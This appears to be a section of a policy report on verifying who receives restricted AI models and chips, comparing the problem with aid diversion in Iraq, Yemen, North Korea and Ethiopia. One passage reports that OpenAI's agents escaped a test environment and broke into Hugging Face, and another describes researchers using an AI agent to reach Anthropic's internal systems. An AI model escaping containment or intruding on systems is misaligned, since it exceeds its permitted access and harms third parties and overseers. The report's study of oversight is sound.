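Several outside bodies examine AI developers or have promised to. Most of them examine the model's behaviour, and only one clearly examines recipients.

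| Outside body | What it examines | Does it cover recipients? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The model, from inside the company | Only if their terms include access records |
| Government testers | How well the safeguards resist misuse | Not in the tests on Fable 5 |
| US officials reviewing Specialized Access | Applications | Yes, in the top tier, before approval |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Internal controls | Possibly |
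| California's incident-reporting law | Reports of severe harm | No, except perhaps where unauthorised use causes such harm |

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture for this purpose the same month. They describe embedded evaluators as a small group with deep access to the model, in contrast to a larger pool of auditors with more independence and less access.

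An evaluator with deep access to the model would still not know who its users are. But an evaluator already on site could easily ask for the account register, and adding it to the evaluator's terms would be little burden for the developer. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator, which is the conflict of interest that distorted the factory audits in Gujarat. It also matters what evaluators may publish, and Goyal and colleagues cite an October Reuters report of a dispute over this. A finding that a named company shouldn't be on the list would be among the hardest to publish.

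Government institutes have so far concentrated on testing safeguards. Before Fable 5's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US government, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent a total of thousands of hours, by Anthropic's count, trying to break the model's safeguards. Such tests show what an ordinary customer could get out of the model, but not which customers have the version with weaker safeguards.

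Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so officials see who asks for the least restricted version of Mythos. But they see applicants' descriptions of themselves before approval, and Anthropic hasn't said that officials also check who logs in later. The other two tiers have no such review.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI signed it. A system for approving users would ordinarily count as an internal control, so the auditor could reasonably test it. But the accord is voluntary, and a company could limit the audit to the model's behaviour without breaking the law.

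State law provides only limited oversight of who gets access to restricted AI models. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. If a stranger used Mythos for two weeks without harming anyone, the developer would apparently not have to report it. Laws that require audits or similar assessments cover other things, such as hiring software in New York City and children's chatbots in California. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits of the leading developers, but it is not law.

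Outside investigators may get only narrow access to an AI company, even after a serious incident. OpenAI's agents, AI systems acting without step-by-step human direction, escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Under the same terms, an auditor checking who receives restricted models probably could not publish any customer's name.

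### The study of auditors' access, data and computing power

Developers and auditors argue mostly about how deep an auditor's access to a model should be. Goyal and colleagues tested whether this focus is justified by measuring how an audit improves with deeper access, more data or more computing power.

The researchers simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network trained to answer one question about another model. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the numerical scores behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, which hold its intermediate calculations, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and computing power by the size of the probe, and ran each combination 64 times.

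In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with different degrees of bias. More queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the bias is in the model's answers, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

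In the second task, the probe had to detect when a dishonest developer had replaced a model's real response to a query with its response to a different query, chosen to look plausible. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored about 0.5 with the answers alone, however many queries it had. With full access it averaged about 0.69, and using more than 100 queries per model helped little.

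In the third task the probe looked for lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Here the first hidden layer made most of the difference:

| What the auditor had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

These scores are for the type of lie the probe was trained on. On other types, the average score of a probe with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some types extra access made it worse. The study's charts also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the auditor's performance. Goyal and colleagues caution that three tasks can't represent all audits, and a better probe might do more with the same resources.

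They conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. Their evidence supports this well for the tasks they studied, but none of those tasks was to find out who uses a model. They say others could test deployment logs and internal documents in the same way. Those are the resources that matter for identifying recipients, because an auditor with access to every hidden layer of Mythos 5.2 would still learn nothing about its customers.

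The second task suggests an analogy. When the developer chose what to report, more reports of the same kind didn't expose the deception, and the probe needed evidence from an earlier stage. A verifier given a longer list of approved users may likewise need evidence from an earlier stage, in this case the system that receives users' requests.

### Sampling requests

A verifier could sample requests at random from that system and trace each one back to an approval, instead of picking names from the developer's list. The verifier would then find an account missing from the list once the sample included one of its requests. OpenAI's API already has a field that marks a request as standard, Blue or Red, so the verifier could sample only Red requests.

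As with the hashes of network traffic, about 3,000 random checks would very probably catch an unapproved account that sent one in every 1,000 Red requests. They would almost certainly miss a user who sent only 20 requests among millions. The verifier needs to see only the account, time and tier of each request, not its contents, which removes one of the developer's better reasons for refusing the checks.

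The method has two weaknesses. First, the developer supplies the log and could alter it, so the verifier would have to watch requests as they arrive or compare the log with an independent record, such as the cloud companies' bills. Second, requests like the Discord group's might trace back to an approved contractor. To catch those, the verifier could choose accounts at random and ask the people behind them to appear with their security keys at short notice.

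Verifiers could also test admission by submitting false applications, for example from a testing firm with an invented client reference, and counting how many the developer approves. The developer's management would need to agree to this beforehand without telling the staff who review applications.

### Withdrawing access and losing the weights

A developer can enforce a decision far faster than any chip authority can, as long as the weights stay on servers the developer controls. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and announced the shutdown the same day. BIS can't switch off a chip in Johor, and its main threat there is to block the next delivery. A verifier who finds a barred user can therefore expect a willing developer to end that user's access within hours.

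Withdrawing access doesn't undo what the user has already done. Someone who spent two weeks using a restricted model to look for security holes keeps the results, and may need only a few of them. Checks on restricted models therefore have to be much more frequent than the twice-yearly reports proposed for data centres.

Closing accounts doesn't cut off access once model weights have been copied off the developer's servers, because anyone with a copy can run it without the developer, remove its safeguards and pass it on. A stolen chip, by contrast, remains a single object that someone might find. Inspecting after weights are lost can establish only how the loss happened, so the verifier has to check the security measures beforehand, including who can copy the file and what data leaves the servers.

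Here too the public depends on the developer's word. In October 2026, researchers at the company Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before the researchers reported it, that it blocked the access the same day, and that nobody had reached the model weights or customers' conversations.

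## What went wrong when host authorities controlled aid distribution

Relief agencies have dealt with hosts that control distribution for much longer than chip authorities have. In Iraq, North Korea and Yemen, a government, or an armed movement acting as one, heavily influenced who received the aid that outsiders supplied or supervised. Investigators and the agencies later documented how these authorities used that power.

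### How Iraq chose its buyers and suppliers

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. From December 1996, the Oil-for-Food Programme let Iraq sell oil again if buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, which paid for food, medicine and other approved goods. Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, later led the Independent Inquiry Committee, which investigated the programme. Its final report, *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005), found that Iraq sold $64.2 billion of oil to 248 companies and bought $34.5 billion of humanitarian goods from 3,614 companies.

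The UN approved the oil price and held the money, but Iraq chose the buyers and the suppliers. Traders would pay a premium over the official price, so an allocation was valuable even to someone who had no use for the oil.

Iraq gave these oil allocations to its friends. Russian companies received almost a third of the oil, and French companies received the next largest share. Both countries had permanent seats on the Security Council, where they could press for an end to the sanctions. Iraq also tried giving oil to American companies. When American policy didn't soften, Iraq gave their share to Russian companies, according to Taha Yassin Ramadan, Iraq's vice president at the time. Iraq also gave allocations to individuals who campaigned against the sanctions.

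Such a beneficiary often had a little-known company sign the contract and sell the oil on to an established trader. The company then paid the beneficiary out of the premium the trader paid. The UN couldn't tell from the contract who controlled the purchase or profited from it. Companies based in the United States and elsewhere bought much of the oil that Iraq had officially sold to Russian firms. A verifier who reads a data centre's tenant list has the same problem when a tenant sublets its chips.

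### The kickbacks

Iraq began taking money from its suppliers in mid-1999 by charging them for transport from the port of Umm Qasr, at rates it could set far above its costs. From mid-2000 it generally demanded another 10 per cent of each contract, often called an after-sales service fee. Suppliers usually had to pay before their goods could enter the country.

Suppliers could recover the kickback by raising their prices. A supplier with $1 million of pumps to sell could write a contract for $1.1 million, collect the full amount from the UN account and pass $100,000 to Iraq through a bank in a neighbouring country or a front company. The kickback would then have come from money meant for humanitarian supplies.

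Between the autumns of 2000 and 2002, Iraq also demanded a surcharge from oil buyers, generally 10 to 30 cents a barrel. The Committee's figures for both schemes are:

| | Kickbacks on goods | Surcharges on oil |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's illicit income | $1.55 billion | $229 million |
| Companies whose contracts involved such payments | 2,253 of 3,614 | 139 of 248 |

The Independent Inquiry Committee cautions that a company counted in these totals didn't necessarily know about the payment, because an agent or a later buyer may have made it. The kickbacks were about 4.5 per cent of the value of the goods. The programme still did a lot of good, and an earlier report, summarised in the Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme*, credits it with reversing a serious food crisis.

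Iraq apparently earned much more from smuggling oil outside the programme than from kickbacks and surcharges within it. The CFR's *Iraq Oil for Food Scandal* cites a 2004 Central Intelligence Agency investigation that estimated the smuggling income at $10.9 billion, over six times its estimate for the other two combined. Even a perfect check of the programme's contracts would not have revealed the smuggling, just as a perfect check of a declared data centre would not reveal a hidden one.

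### Those who could have noticed

Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) held the programme's account for the UN. BNP and its affiliates also issued about three-quarters of the letters of credit (bank promises to pay the seller) that financed the oil purchases. In some of these deals, a large company financed a purchase in the name of a shell company and asked the bank to keep its role secret, and BNP didn't tell the UN. The Committee found no evidence that the bank knew about or approved the surcharges that some customers paid through its accounts, but concluded that it was uniquely placed to investigate them and had failed to do so. A chip supplier has a similar conflict of interest if it has to question a data centre's customers while hoping to sell the data centre more chips.

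The UN also hired a private Dutch firm, Saybolt, to inspect oil exports. Two oil companies bribed one of its inspectors to let a tanker take on more oil than the UN had authorised. They managed this only twice, because the tanker's captain alerted the authorities. The UN, not Iraq, had hired Saybolt, so taking the choice of auditor away from the host, as the Gujarat researchers took it away from factories, doesn't remove the danger of bribery.

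Written assurances did little to prevent surcharges on Iraqi oil. Oil companies and traders added a standard clause to their contracts stating that the seller had paid no surcharge, although nearly everyone in the market knew that the oil couldn't be bought without one. One trader's agent admitted fabricating such a clause afterwards. This is a reason not to rely on sworn statements or end-use certificates about chips.

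Pressure on prices worked better. Members of the Security Council's sanctions committee insisted on setting the official oil price retroactively, which presumably left buyers unsure whether they would have enough margin to pay a surcharge. Demand for the oil fell, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in autumn 2002. The committee achieved this without identifying the final buyers.

### The child-mortality survey

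Iraq seemed to offer a natural comparison between two ways of distributing aid. The government distributed the programme's supplies in the centre and south, where at least 80 per cent of the population lived. UN agencies distributed them in three northern governorates, which had become an autonomous Kurdish area after Saddam Hussein withdrew his army.

In 1999 the UN children's agency, Unicef, surveyed child mortality in both areas. The results appear in Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, as deaths before the age of five per 1,000 births:

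| | Centre and south | North |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the survey | Unicef with the government, which supplied the interviewers | Unicef directly |
| Households | About 24,000 | About 14,000 |
| Before the rise | 59 (1990) | 72 (1987) |
| In 1991 | 116 | 128 |
| Later | 142 (1998) | 68 (1993) |

According to these figures, the rate in the north soon fell back while the rate in government-run areas kept rising. A reader could easily have concluded that UN distribution was saving children's lives and that government distribution had led to more deaths.

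Dyson and Cetorelli show that the figures for the centre and south were false. Three later national surveys, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, found no huge rise after 1990, and all put the rate for 1995 to 2000 at around 40. The organisers of the 2004 survey suspected that mothers were leaving out deaths, so they re-interviewed every household, but the rate still came out low. Under-reporting therefore seems unlikely to explain the difference. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted, though they don't know whether it did this during the interviews or when staff entered the data.

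Without those figures, the comparison can't show that UN distribution worked better. The northern figures alone can't show it either, because the rate there had fallen to 68 by 1993, more than three years before Iraq sold any oil under the programme. Dyson and Cetorelli attribute the earlier rise in the north mainly to Saddam Hussein's persecution of the Kurds. Even so, UN agencies may well have distributed supplies more fairly than the government did.

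The fraud went undetected even though Unicef had trained the interviewers and tested the questionnaire, and an independent panel of experts had reviewed the procedures and the quality of the data. Repeat interviews had revealed more about a smaller survey in Baghdad in 1995, which also used government field staff and had suggested a rate of about 245. One of the researchers went back to the same mothers in the next two years, with a Jordanian interviewer and an international supervisor on each team, and many of the mothers did not confirm the deaths recorded earlier.

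The error took years to correct. Opponents of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used the 1999 figures to warn against it, and Tony Blair, who was British prime minister during the invasion, cited a similar mortality rate in 2010 to defend it. Dyson himself still argued in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* (2006) that mortality rose sharply. The UN quietly revised its estimates in 2009, but as of 2017 Unicef had neither acknowledged the error nor released the data.

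### North Korea's limits on monitors

The UN's World Food Programme (WFP) began sending food to North Korea in 1995, during a famine. The government distributed the food and kept WFP's monitors out of some counties. In the others, monitors had to arrange visits in advance and travel with official escorts. For years the government also refused to admit Korean-speaking international staff, so monitors needed government interpreters to ask families about their rations. The families' answers were weak evidence that the food had arrived, because a family that had received nothing would have had good reason not to say so in front of officials.

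WFP responded with a rule known as "no access, no food" and sent no food to counties its staff couldn't visit. This kept food out of places WFP couldn't monitor at all, but it did less to protect food in open counties, where officials knew when the monitors were coming. BIS could adopt a similar rule and approve chips only for sites that admit inspectors. That would exclude hosts that refuse all visits, but announced visits to the remaining sites would be no more reliable than they are now.

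### Yemen and the dispute over registration

In Yemen's civil war, the Houthi movement (Ansar Allah) took control of the capital, Sana'a, and of areas where most Yemenis live. *Houthi Diversion of Humanitarian Assistance in Yemen* (2024), a report by the advocacy group Counter Extremism Project, describes a Houthi council that decides who is on aid lists, issues travel permits to aid workers and chooses which local organisations may be contractors. The World Food Programme's findings from 2018 are consistent with this account.

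WFP investigated that year because more and more people were reporting food aid for sale in Sana'a's markets. In December it announced that its monitors had evidence, including photographs, of trucks illicitly removing food from distribution centres. They had also found that local officials were manipulating the selection of recipients and that distribution records were false. WFP (2019) told its executive board in January that an estimated 1,200 tonnes of food might have gone missing in two months. The food came from seven centres run by a local partner under the Houthis' education ministry. Of the intended recipients at those centres who answered WFP's questions, 60 per cent had received nothing.

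In June 2019, David Beasley, then head of WFP, told the Security Council about people in Sana'a who had received no food although their thumbprints were on the distribution list, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2019). Somebody had invented the deliveries. WFP could discover this because it had ways of reaching recipients without going through the partner. A call centre in Jordan telephoned households every month, WFP ran a complaints hotline, and two private companies monitored places its own staff couldn't easily reach.

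WFP wanted to select the recipients itself and register them with biometrics such as fingerprints or iris scans, so that nobody could collect food in someone else's name. The Houthi authorities signed agreements on this in December 2018 and January 2019. In April they objected to the planned introduction of biometrics, according to WFP (2019). Devex's *Biometrics disagreement leads to food aid suspension in Yemen* reports that they said Yemeni law didn't allow WFP to control the data.

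That objection deserves some weight, since any authority might hesitate to let a foreign organisation hold the biometric data of millions of people in wartime. But it doesn't explain why the authorities also blocked monitoring visits. Beasley said that in the northern governorate of Saada they had blocked 79 per cent of visits by the private monitors and 66 per cent of those by WFP's own staff. He added that aid was also diverted in areas under Yemen's internationally recognised government, but that WFP got cooperation there in dealing with the problem.

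In June 2019 WFP suspended general food distribution in Sana'a city, which affected 850,000 people, about 8 per cent of the more than 10 million it was feeding in Yemen. It continued its nutrition programmes for malnourished children and for pregnant and nursing women, according to WFP's *World Food Programme begins partial suspension of aid in Yemen*. WFP had been negotiating over registration since December 2017, and Beasley had told the Council that a suspension went "against every fibre of our being". A host that knows an agency is this reluctant to suspend aid can expect a long series of warnings before it loses anything.

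The suspension produced an agreement within about two months. The Houthis signed written guarantees on 3 August, according to UN News' *UN food aid to Yemen will fully resume after two-month break* (2019). WFP's *World Food Programme welcomes progress* says they promised to let in the staff and equipment needed for registration and to give WFP unimpeded access. Arab News' *UN resumes Sanaa aid distribution halted after Houthi thefts* reports that WFP planned to register 9 million people.

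WFP resumed distribution after the Houthis signed an agreement but before it had registered those people. More than three years later, in October 2022, an internal WFP audit (WFP, 2022) found that bureaucratic hurdles and restrictive regulations were still severely impeding the selection and registration of recipients nationwide. A later suspension of aid in Ethiopia led to much deeper changes. The lesson for a chip authority is to resume deliveries in stages, each after an inspection or a completed register, rather than in return for a signature.

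The Houthis also restricted access to data on hunger. The Sana'a Center, a Yemeni research organisation, reports that the Houthis routinely forbade analysts to take the raw data out of the country. In 2022 they also stopped analysts inside Yemen from seeing it. Only the Houthi council and WFP had access to the server. WFP refused to share the data, perhaps because it needed to stay on good terms with the host authorities, and so helped keep the evidence from other outsiders.

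As in Iraq, the aid still did much good. WFP's *Inter-Agency Humanitarian Evaluation of the Yemen Crisis* (2022), an independent evaluation of the whole relief effort, found that it had saved lives despite weak oversight and poor data. But in August 2025 the Houthis detained 38 WFP employees, and WFP suspended its work in their areas. In January 2026 it ended the contracts of all 365 staff there, according to L'Orient Today's *WFP terminates all staff contracts in Yemen* (2026). A few months later, WFP still had 38 staff in detention, according to its own update (2026). Private auditors would have to consider the risk that an unfriendly state might detain their local employees.

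### Counterparts in AI compute

The three cases show six distinct failures. Some have already occurred in the control of AI chips, or have at least been alleged, while the others are only plausible.

| Failure | Clearest case | Counterpart in AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting recipients for loyalty | Iraq's oil allocations | Plausible |
| Taking a share | Iraq's kickbacks | Plausible for the host itself; resale by intermediaries alleged |
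| Inventing recipients | Thumbprints in Sana'a | Plausible |
| Steering monitors | North Korea's closed counties | Observed in export checks generally; staging alleged for AI servers |
| Corrupting the data | Iraq's mortality survey | Plausible; false shipping papers alleged |
| Exploiting suppliers' reluctance to cut off the needy | Yemen | None in this form; a commercial version is plausible |

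A host with close ties to its government could easily reserve scarce chips for political allies, but there is no public evidence that one has. BIS might not object, because its rules exclude particular users but don't require fair distribution among the rest. Favouritism would matter more for restricted AI models, which are supposed to reach the organisations that can best use them for defence.

An operator could take a share of the compute by using a tenth of the chips for its own undeclared work and recording them as idle. The alleged smuggling of servers to China is more like the sale of food aid in Sana'a's markets, but prosecutors mostly accuse intermediaries, not the host's government.

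An operator could also record a hidden tenant's work under the name of a real one. A verifier could adapt WFP's telephone calls to check for this, by asking each listed tenant how many chips it used and comparing the answer with the operator's records. This should work if the operator used the tenant's name without permission, but it would fail if the tenant had agreed to lend its name. Hungry people had reason to say that their food hadn't come, whereas a tenant paid to act as a front loses nothing by confirming a false record.

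Of these failures, steering has the best-documented counterpart, which is the Chinese commerce ministry's control over American end-use checks. The replica servers alleged in the Super Micro case would be a more elaborate form of steering.

No public case shows an AI host falsifying its usage data on the scale of Iraq's survey, but a host that runs its own monitoring system, as G42 plans to, would have the opportunity. Unicef's experience suggests that an expert review of the system's design wouldn't be enough, and that the verifier should also repeat some of the measurements with its own staff.

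Withholding the next shipment of chips from a data centre wouldn't starve anyone, so a host can't put a supplier under the pressure WFP faced to keep delivering. The host could still argue that a cutoff would harm hospitals and universities that rent capacity in the same building. Suppliers also have a commercial reason to keep delivering, because every refused delivery is a lost sale.

### Where the comparison breaks down

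Food can't be inspected once it has been eaten, so WFP had to rely on recipients' memories and whatever photographs its monitors had taken. A chip lasts for years, so a verifier who misses it in one inspection can look for it in the next, and its work can be metered as it happens.

WFP had no reliable register of who was receiving its food in Sana'a, so it stopped general distribution to the whole city, including the families it most wanted to feed. A cloud operator or AI developer can instead cut off one customer's access and leave the others' in place. Because innocent users keep their access, the authority imposing the restriction has much less reason to delay a decision.

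However, the host usually controls both the measurement of usage and the ability to cut off access. If it ignores an instruction to close an account, BIS has to fall back on stopping chip deliveries, which gives it less leverage than WFP had. People need food every month, so WFP could stop the supply and see an effect within weeks, but an operator that already has 10,000 chips can go on serving the barred tenant for years without another delivery.

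## When handing distribution to an outside body works

In Yemen, the Houthis obstructed the World Food Programme's attempts to register recipients for years after promising to allow it. The alternative to host-controlled distribution is for an outside body to choose or register the recipients, while the host supplies only the site and what it needs to run, such as guards or electricity. UN agencies distributed supplies this way in northern Iraq under the Oil-for-Food Programme, but the surviving figures aren't enough to judge how well it worked. There is better evidence from food aid in Ethiopia, international health grants, a uranium store in Kazakhstan and publicly funded supercomputers, although the host keeps some control in each case.

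### Ethiopia's recipient lists

Until 2023, WFP delivered food in Ethiopia without knowing who would receive it. Regional governments chose the households and gave WFP only the total number of people in each district. According to the WFP Office of the Inspector General's *Internal Audit of WFP Operations in Ethiopia* (2025), community leaders often collected the food for households and shared it out by their own criteria. Staff at distribution points checked names or thumbprints against paper lists, and there was no central register.

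In March 2023, staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) visited Tigray, a region of northern Ethiopia emerging from civil war, and found evidence of widespread diversion of food aid. USAID Office of Inspector General's *Emergency Food Assistance in Ethiopia* (2025) reports that USAID suspended food aid to Tigray on 3 May. USAID extended the suspension to the whole country on 7 June, and the World Food Programme (WFP) did the same. On its visits, USAID found diversion in six of the country's 11 regions and one of its two self-governing cities.

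In 2021 USAID adopted a "no regrets" approach to preventing famine, which meant expanding aid into places it couldn't monitor adequately. It had no monitoring plan for the country and relied on virtual meetings and unverified reports from the organisations it funded. The inspector general concluded that better monitoring would probably have revealed the diversion earlier. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from closer monitoring and the end of the war, rather than from who held the lists.

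It is still unclear who organised the diversion. According to a donors' briefing seen by Reuters, USAID believed that federal and regional government bodies had arranged for food to go to military units. WFP's investigators examined three regions and found no evidence that WFP's staff or partners were involved in a large scheme to divert food before it reached recipients. WFP counts some government bodies as partners, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile fully. The investigators did find that a lot of food was resold after distribution.

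Before aid resumed, WFP took over several steps that regional governments had controlled:

| Step | Before the suspension | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how many people need food | Federal government | Federal government, with extra data from WFP |
| Choosing districts | Federal government | Federal government |
| Choosing households | Regional governments | WFP and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) |
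| Keeping the register | Regional governments | WFP |
| Planning each distribution | Regional governments | WFP and NGOs |
| Handing out the food | Government and NGOs | NGOs |

Community meetings now apply written criteria to choose households, and an NGO draws up a first list. WFP checks the list with door-to-door visits and repeats the selection if errors exceed 15 per cent of the eligible households. WFP says the list goes on public display, and an appeals committee at each site hears complaints that someone was wrongly included or left out. In the first phase, WFP registered 1.7 million households, or about 10.2 million people.

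The Ethiopian government gave up more control over food for refugees, agreeing to withdraw entirely from its dispatch, storage and distribution, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. resumes food aid deliveries to Ethiopia after halt over ‘widespread’ theft* (2023). WFP took sole charge of all 24 warehouses in the refugee camps. Elsewhere, Ethiopian officials kept a say over the recipient lists. USAID required only that its partners approve the lists jointly with the officials, according to PBS's *U.S. will resume food aid to millions in Ethiopia after monthslong pause*.

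Aid to Ethiopia resumed in stages, whereas in Sana'a a signed promise was enough to restart it. WFP reports that it tested the new system with small distributions in Tigray, restarted food aid for refugees in October 2023 and then expanded to four regions. USAID resumed aid nationally on 14 November for a one-year trial.

### What the Ethiopian reform achieved

WFP can now check its own lists, which is the best evidence of improvement. Its biometric register revealed 33,391 duplicate records that a paper list would probably have missed. Only 943 of them appeared in food collection records. Auditors also found 508 possible double collections, about 0.03 per cent of the transactions in the system.

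Monitoring also looks much better, although the percentages overstate the improvement. WFP monitored 70 per cent of 1,838 relief sites in 2023 and 94 per cent of 1,199 in 2024. The number of monitored sites fell from about 1,290 to 1,130, so coverage rose because WFP had fewer sites to monitor. Even so, a local official planning to steal food in 2024 had much less chance of finding an unmonitored site.

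Neither inspector general gives a rate of diversion before and after the reform. The WFP auditors reported that donors and partners thought the reform was effective, but travel restrictions kept the auditors from visiting Tigray. They also found that recipients were still selling food, mainly to pay for other needs such as soap, grain milling and transport. WFP's new controls were not designed to prevent these sales, and the auditors asked WFP to distinguish them from diversion.

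That distinction matters more for chips than for food aid. A family that sells some of its flour to buy soap still benefits from the aid, but an approved tenant that sublets its chips to a barred company defeats the control. Ethiopia's experience suggests that an accurate list of first recipients does little to stop resale.

The reform also left out nutrition programmes and school meals, which served about 40 per cent of WFP's recipients. Local authorities continued to run many of these programmes, and WFP monitored fewer than 60 per cent of the programmes' sites in late 2024. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *U.S.-Funded Food Commodities Diverted to Online Marketplace in Ethiopia* says investigators received reports in January 2025 that American food for malnourished people was on sale online. They found 25 listings but couldn't verify the quantity or whether the food was genuine.

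Some controls over general food distribution were also incomplete. In May 2025, WFP still managed 30 per cent of its food recipients through an older system with weak identity checks. It had not yet bought the devices to check fingerprints or other biometrics when people collected food. Some WFP users could reactivate a household on the list and approve the change themselves.

An outside body that takes over distribution has to keep paying for it after donors turn their attention elsewhere. WFP's Ethiopian office estimated the added cost at $88.9 million, of which 71 per cent was the recurring cost of working through NGOs instead of regional governments. That is about a fifth of the $420 million the office spent directly on operations in 2024, although the two figures may not cover the same period. By August 2025 the office was $187 million short for the next six months and planned to cut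 at least 37 per cent of its posts.

### The Global Fund's choice of grant managers

The Global Fund finances programmes against HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. A national committee that includes civil society groups normally nominates an organisation, often the health ministry, to manage each grant. The Fund's *Additional Safeguard Policy* (2019) lets it choose the organisation itself when existing controls suggest its money could be in jeopardy.

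This delegation is more limited than WFP's in Ethiopia. The Fund chooses who manages the money, not which patients get medicine, and national health programmes still do much of the work. In the countries that the Global Fund Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Global Fund’s Additional Safeguard Policy (ASP)* (2024) examined closely, the Fund led the selection of these managers only when it first applied the policy. The national committee usually selected them again for later grants.

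The policy still moved a lot of money out of government control. In August 2024 it covered 29 of the Fund's portfolios, most of them national programmes. Those 29 portfolios had received 37 per cent of the Fund's payments to countries in the previous funding cycle. Health ministries and other national bodies managed 29 per cent of spending under the policy, compared with 75 per cent elsewhere.

The inspector general found that the policy and related financial controls had "largely safeguarded" the Fund's investments. The Fund had less misspent money to recover, and payments continued. Over three funding cycles, the share of budgets the Fund paid out rose from 83 to 90 per cent under the policy and from 84 to 86 per cent elsewhere. In Burundi, the Fund had the UN Development Programme manage all its grants after 2016, when other donors had suspended direct support to the government.

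These results show that the Fund could keep paying in difficult places, but they are weaker evidence that the money reached patients. The inspector general found it very difficult to link health results to the policy and concluded only that in most cases earlier trends continued without a major decline. Many of the portfolios also had extra controls on cash or an outside firm watching the accounts, so the results can't all be attributed to the choice of manager. The inspector general works for the Fund, whose managers asked for the review, but it freely criticised them over how the policy ends.

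The policy is supposed to be temporary, but 17 of the 29 portfolios had been under it for more than ten years, and only three had ever left. Some officials called it a "life sentence". Only ten of the 23 countries with a national committee had received criteria for leaving. In its reply, the Global Fund (2024) admitted that it didn't systematically monitor progress towards those criteria, and promised to develop exit plans with the countries.

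### A uranium bank on Kazakhstan's soil

The IAEA owns a bank of up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill the core of one large power reactor, at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium in 2019. It is meant to reassure countries with nuclear power that they can get fuel if their suppliers cut them off, so they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

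Under a host agreement signed in 2015, the Kazakh plant stores the uranium, and Kazakhstan is responsible for the site's safety and security. The IAEA owns the uranium and decides who may receive it. Donors outside Kazakhstan, including the United States, the European Union and a private foundation, paid for nearly all of it. The host therefore has no recipient list to manipulate and little financial influence over the IAEA.

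The IAEA's board set the criteria for releasing fuel in advance. A country must have lost its fuel supply and be unable to replace it on the market, from another government or by any other means. It must have an agreement that puts all its peaceful nuclear activities under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA must also have found no diversion of the country's declared material, and the board must have no pending question about the country's compliance. The director general decides whether the country meets these criteria, and the country pays in advance at market prices.

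No country appears to have drawn on the bank yet, so nobody knows whether Kazakhstan would let the uranium leave if a powerful neighbour objected to the recipient. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so a shipment would probably have to cross Russia or China. The bank shows that a state will accept an agreement like this, but not that the agreement would survive a dispute.

Stored uranium is also much easier to check than computing power. An inspector can count and weigh the cylinders, and they have to leave the building before a distant customer can use the uranium, while computing power can be used remotely.

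### Research supercomputers

Public research computing is the closest parallel to distributing controlled AI compute. EuroHPC, a body that the EU set up with participating countries, helps buy supercomputers and places them in national computing centres. Its share of the computing time on each machine matches the EU's share of the purchase cost, up to half for the largest machines. On LUMI, in Finland, EuroHPC allocates half the time, and the countries that paid the rest of the cost allocate the other half.

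Researchers apply to EuroHPC for its half of the computing time, and outside scientists judge their proposals. The computing centre then opens accounts for the winners. EuroHPC's founding rules require a certified audit of users' access time and an annual report on it from the centre. This gives EuroHPC a formal check that it gets the hours it paid for. But the check relies on the host's meters, and a correct total doesn't show that the approved researcher was the person using the account.

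The United States runs a looser scheme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. Government agencies and companies contribute computing time, and reviewers assess researchers' proposals. Each contributor decides how much to offer, so no single rule sets how a machine's time is divided between the host and outside users.

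Outside review addresses a failure seen in Iraq, where the host gave valuable allocations to its friends. Its use at national computing centres is a weak test of security, because a centre has little to gain from secretly admitting a barred user. Reviewers also judge projects on scientific merit, so a front company with a competent research team could pass.

### Testing the conditions

No case shows the effect of one condition on its own, and the Ethiopian reform changed nearly everything at once. The table gives a judgement of how well the cases support each condition. Its last column and everything below about AI data centres are inference, because nobody is known to have run a commercial AI data centre this way.

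| Condition | Support from the cases | What a foreign data centre would need (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| The body keeps its own recipient list | Strong | Tenants apply to the body, which issues their logins |
| Unannounced access | Moderate | A standing right of entry for resident inspectors |
| Control of supply | Strong for food, untested for uranium | Ownership of the chips, or delivery in instalments |
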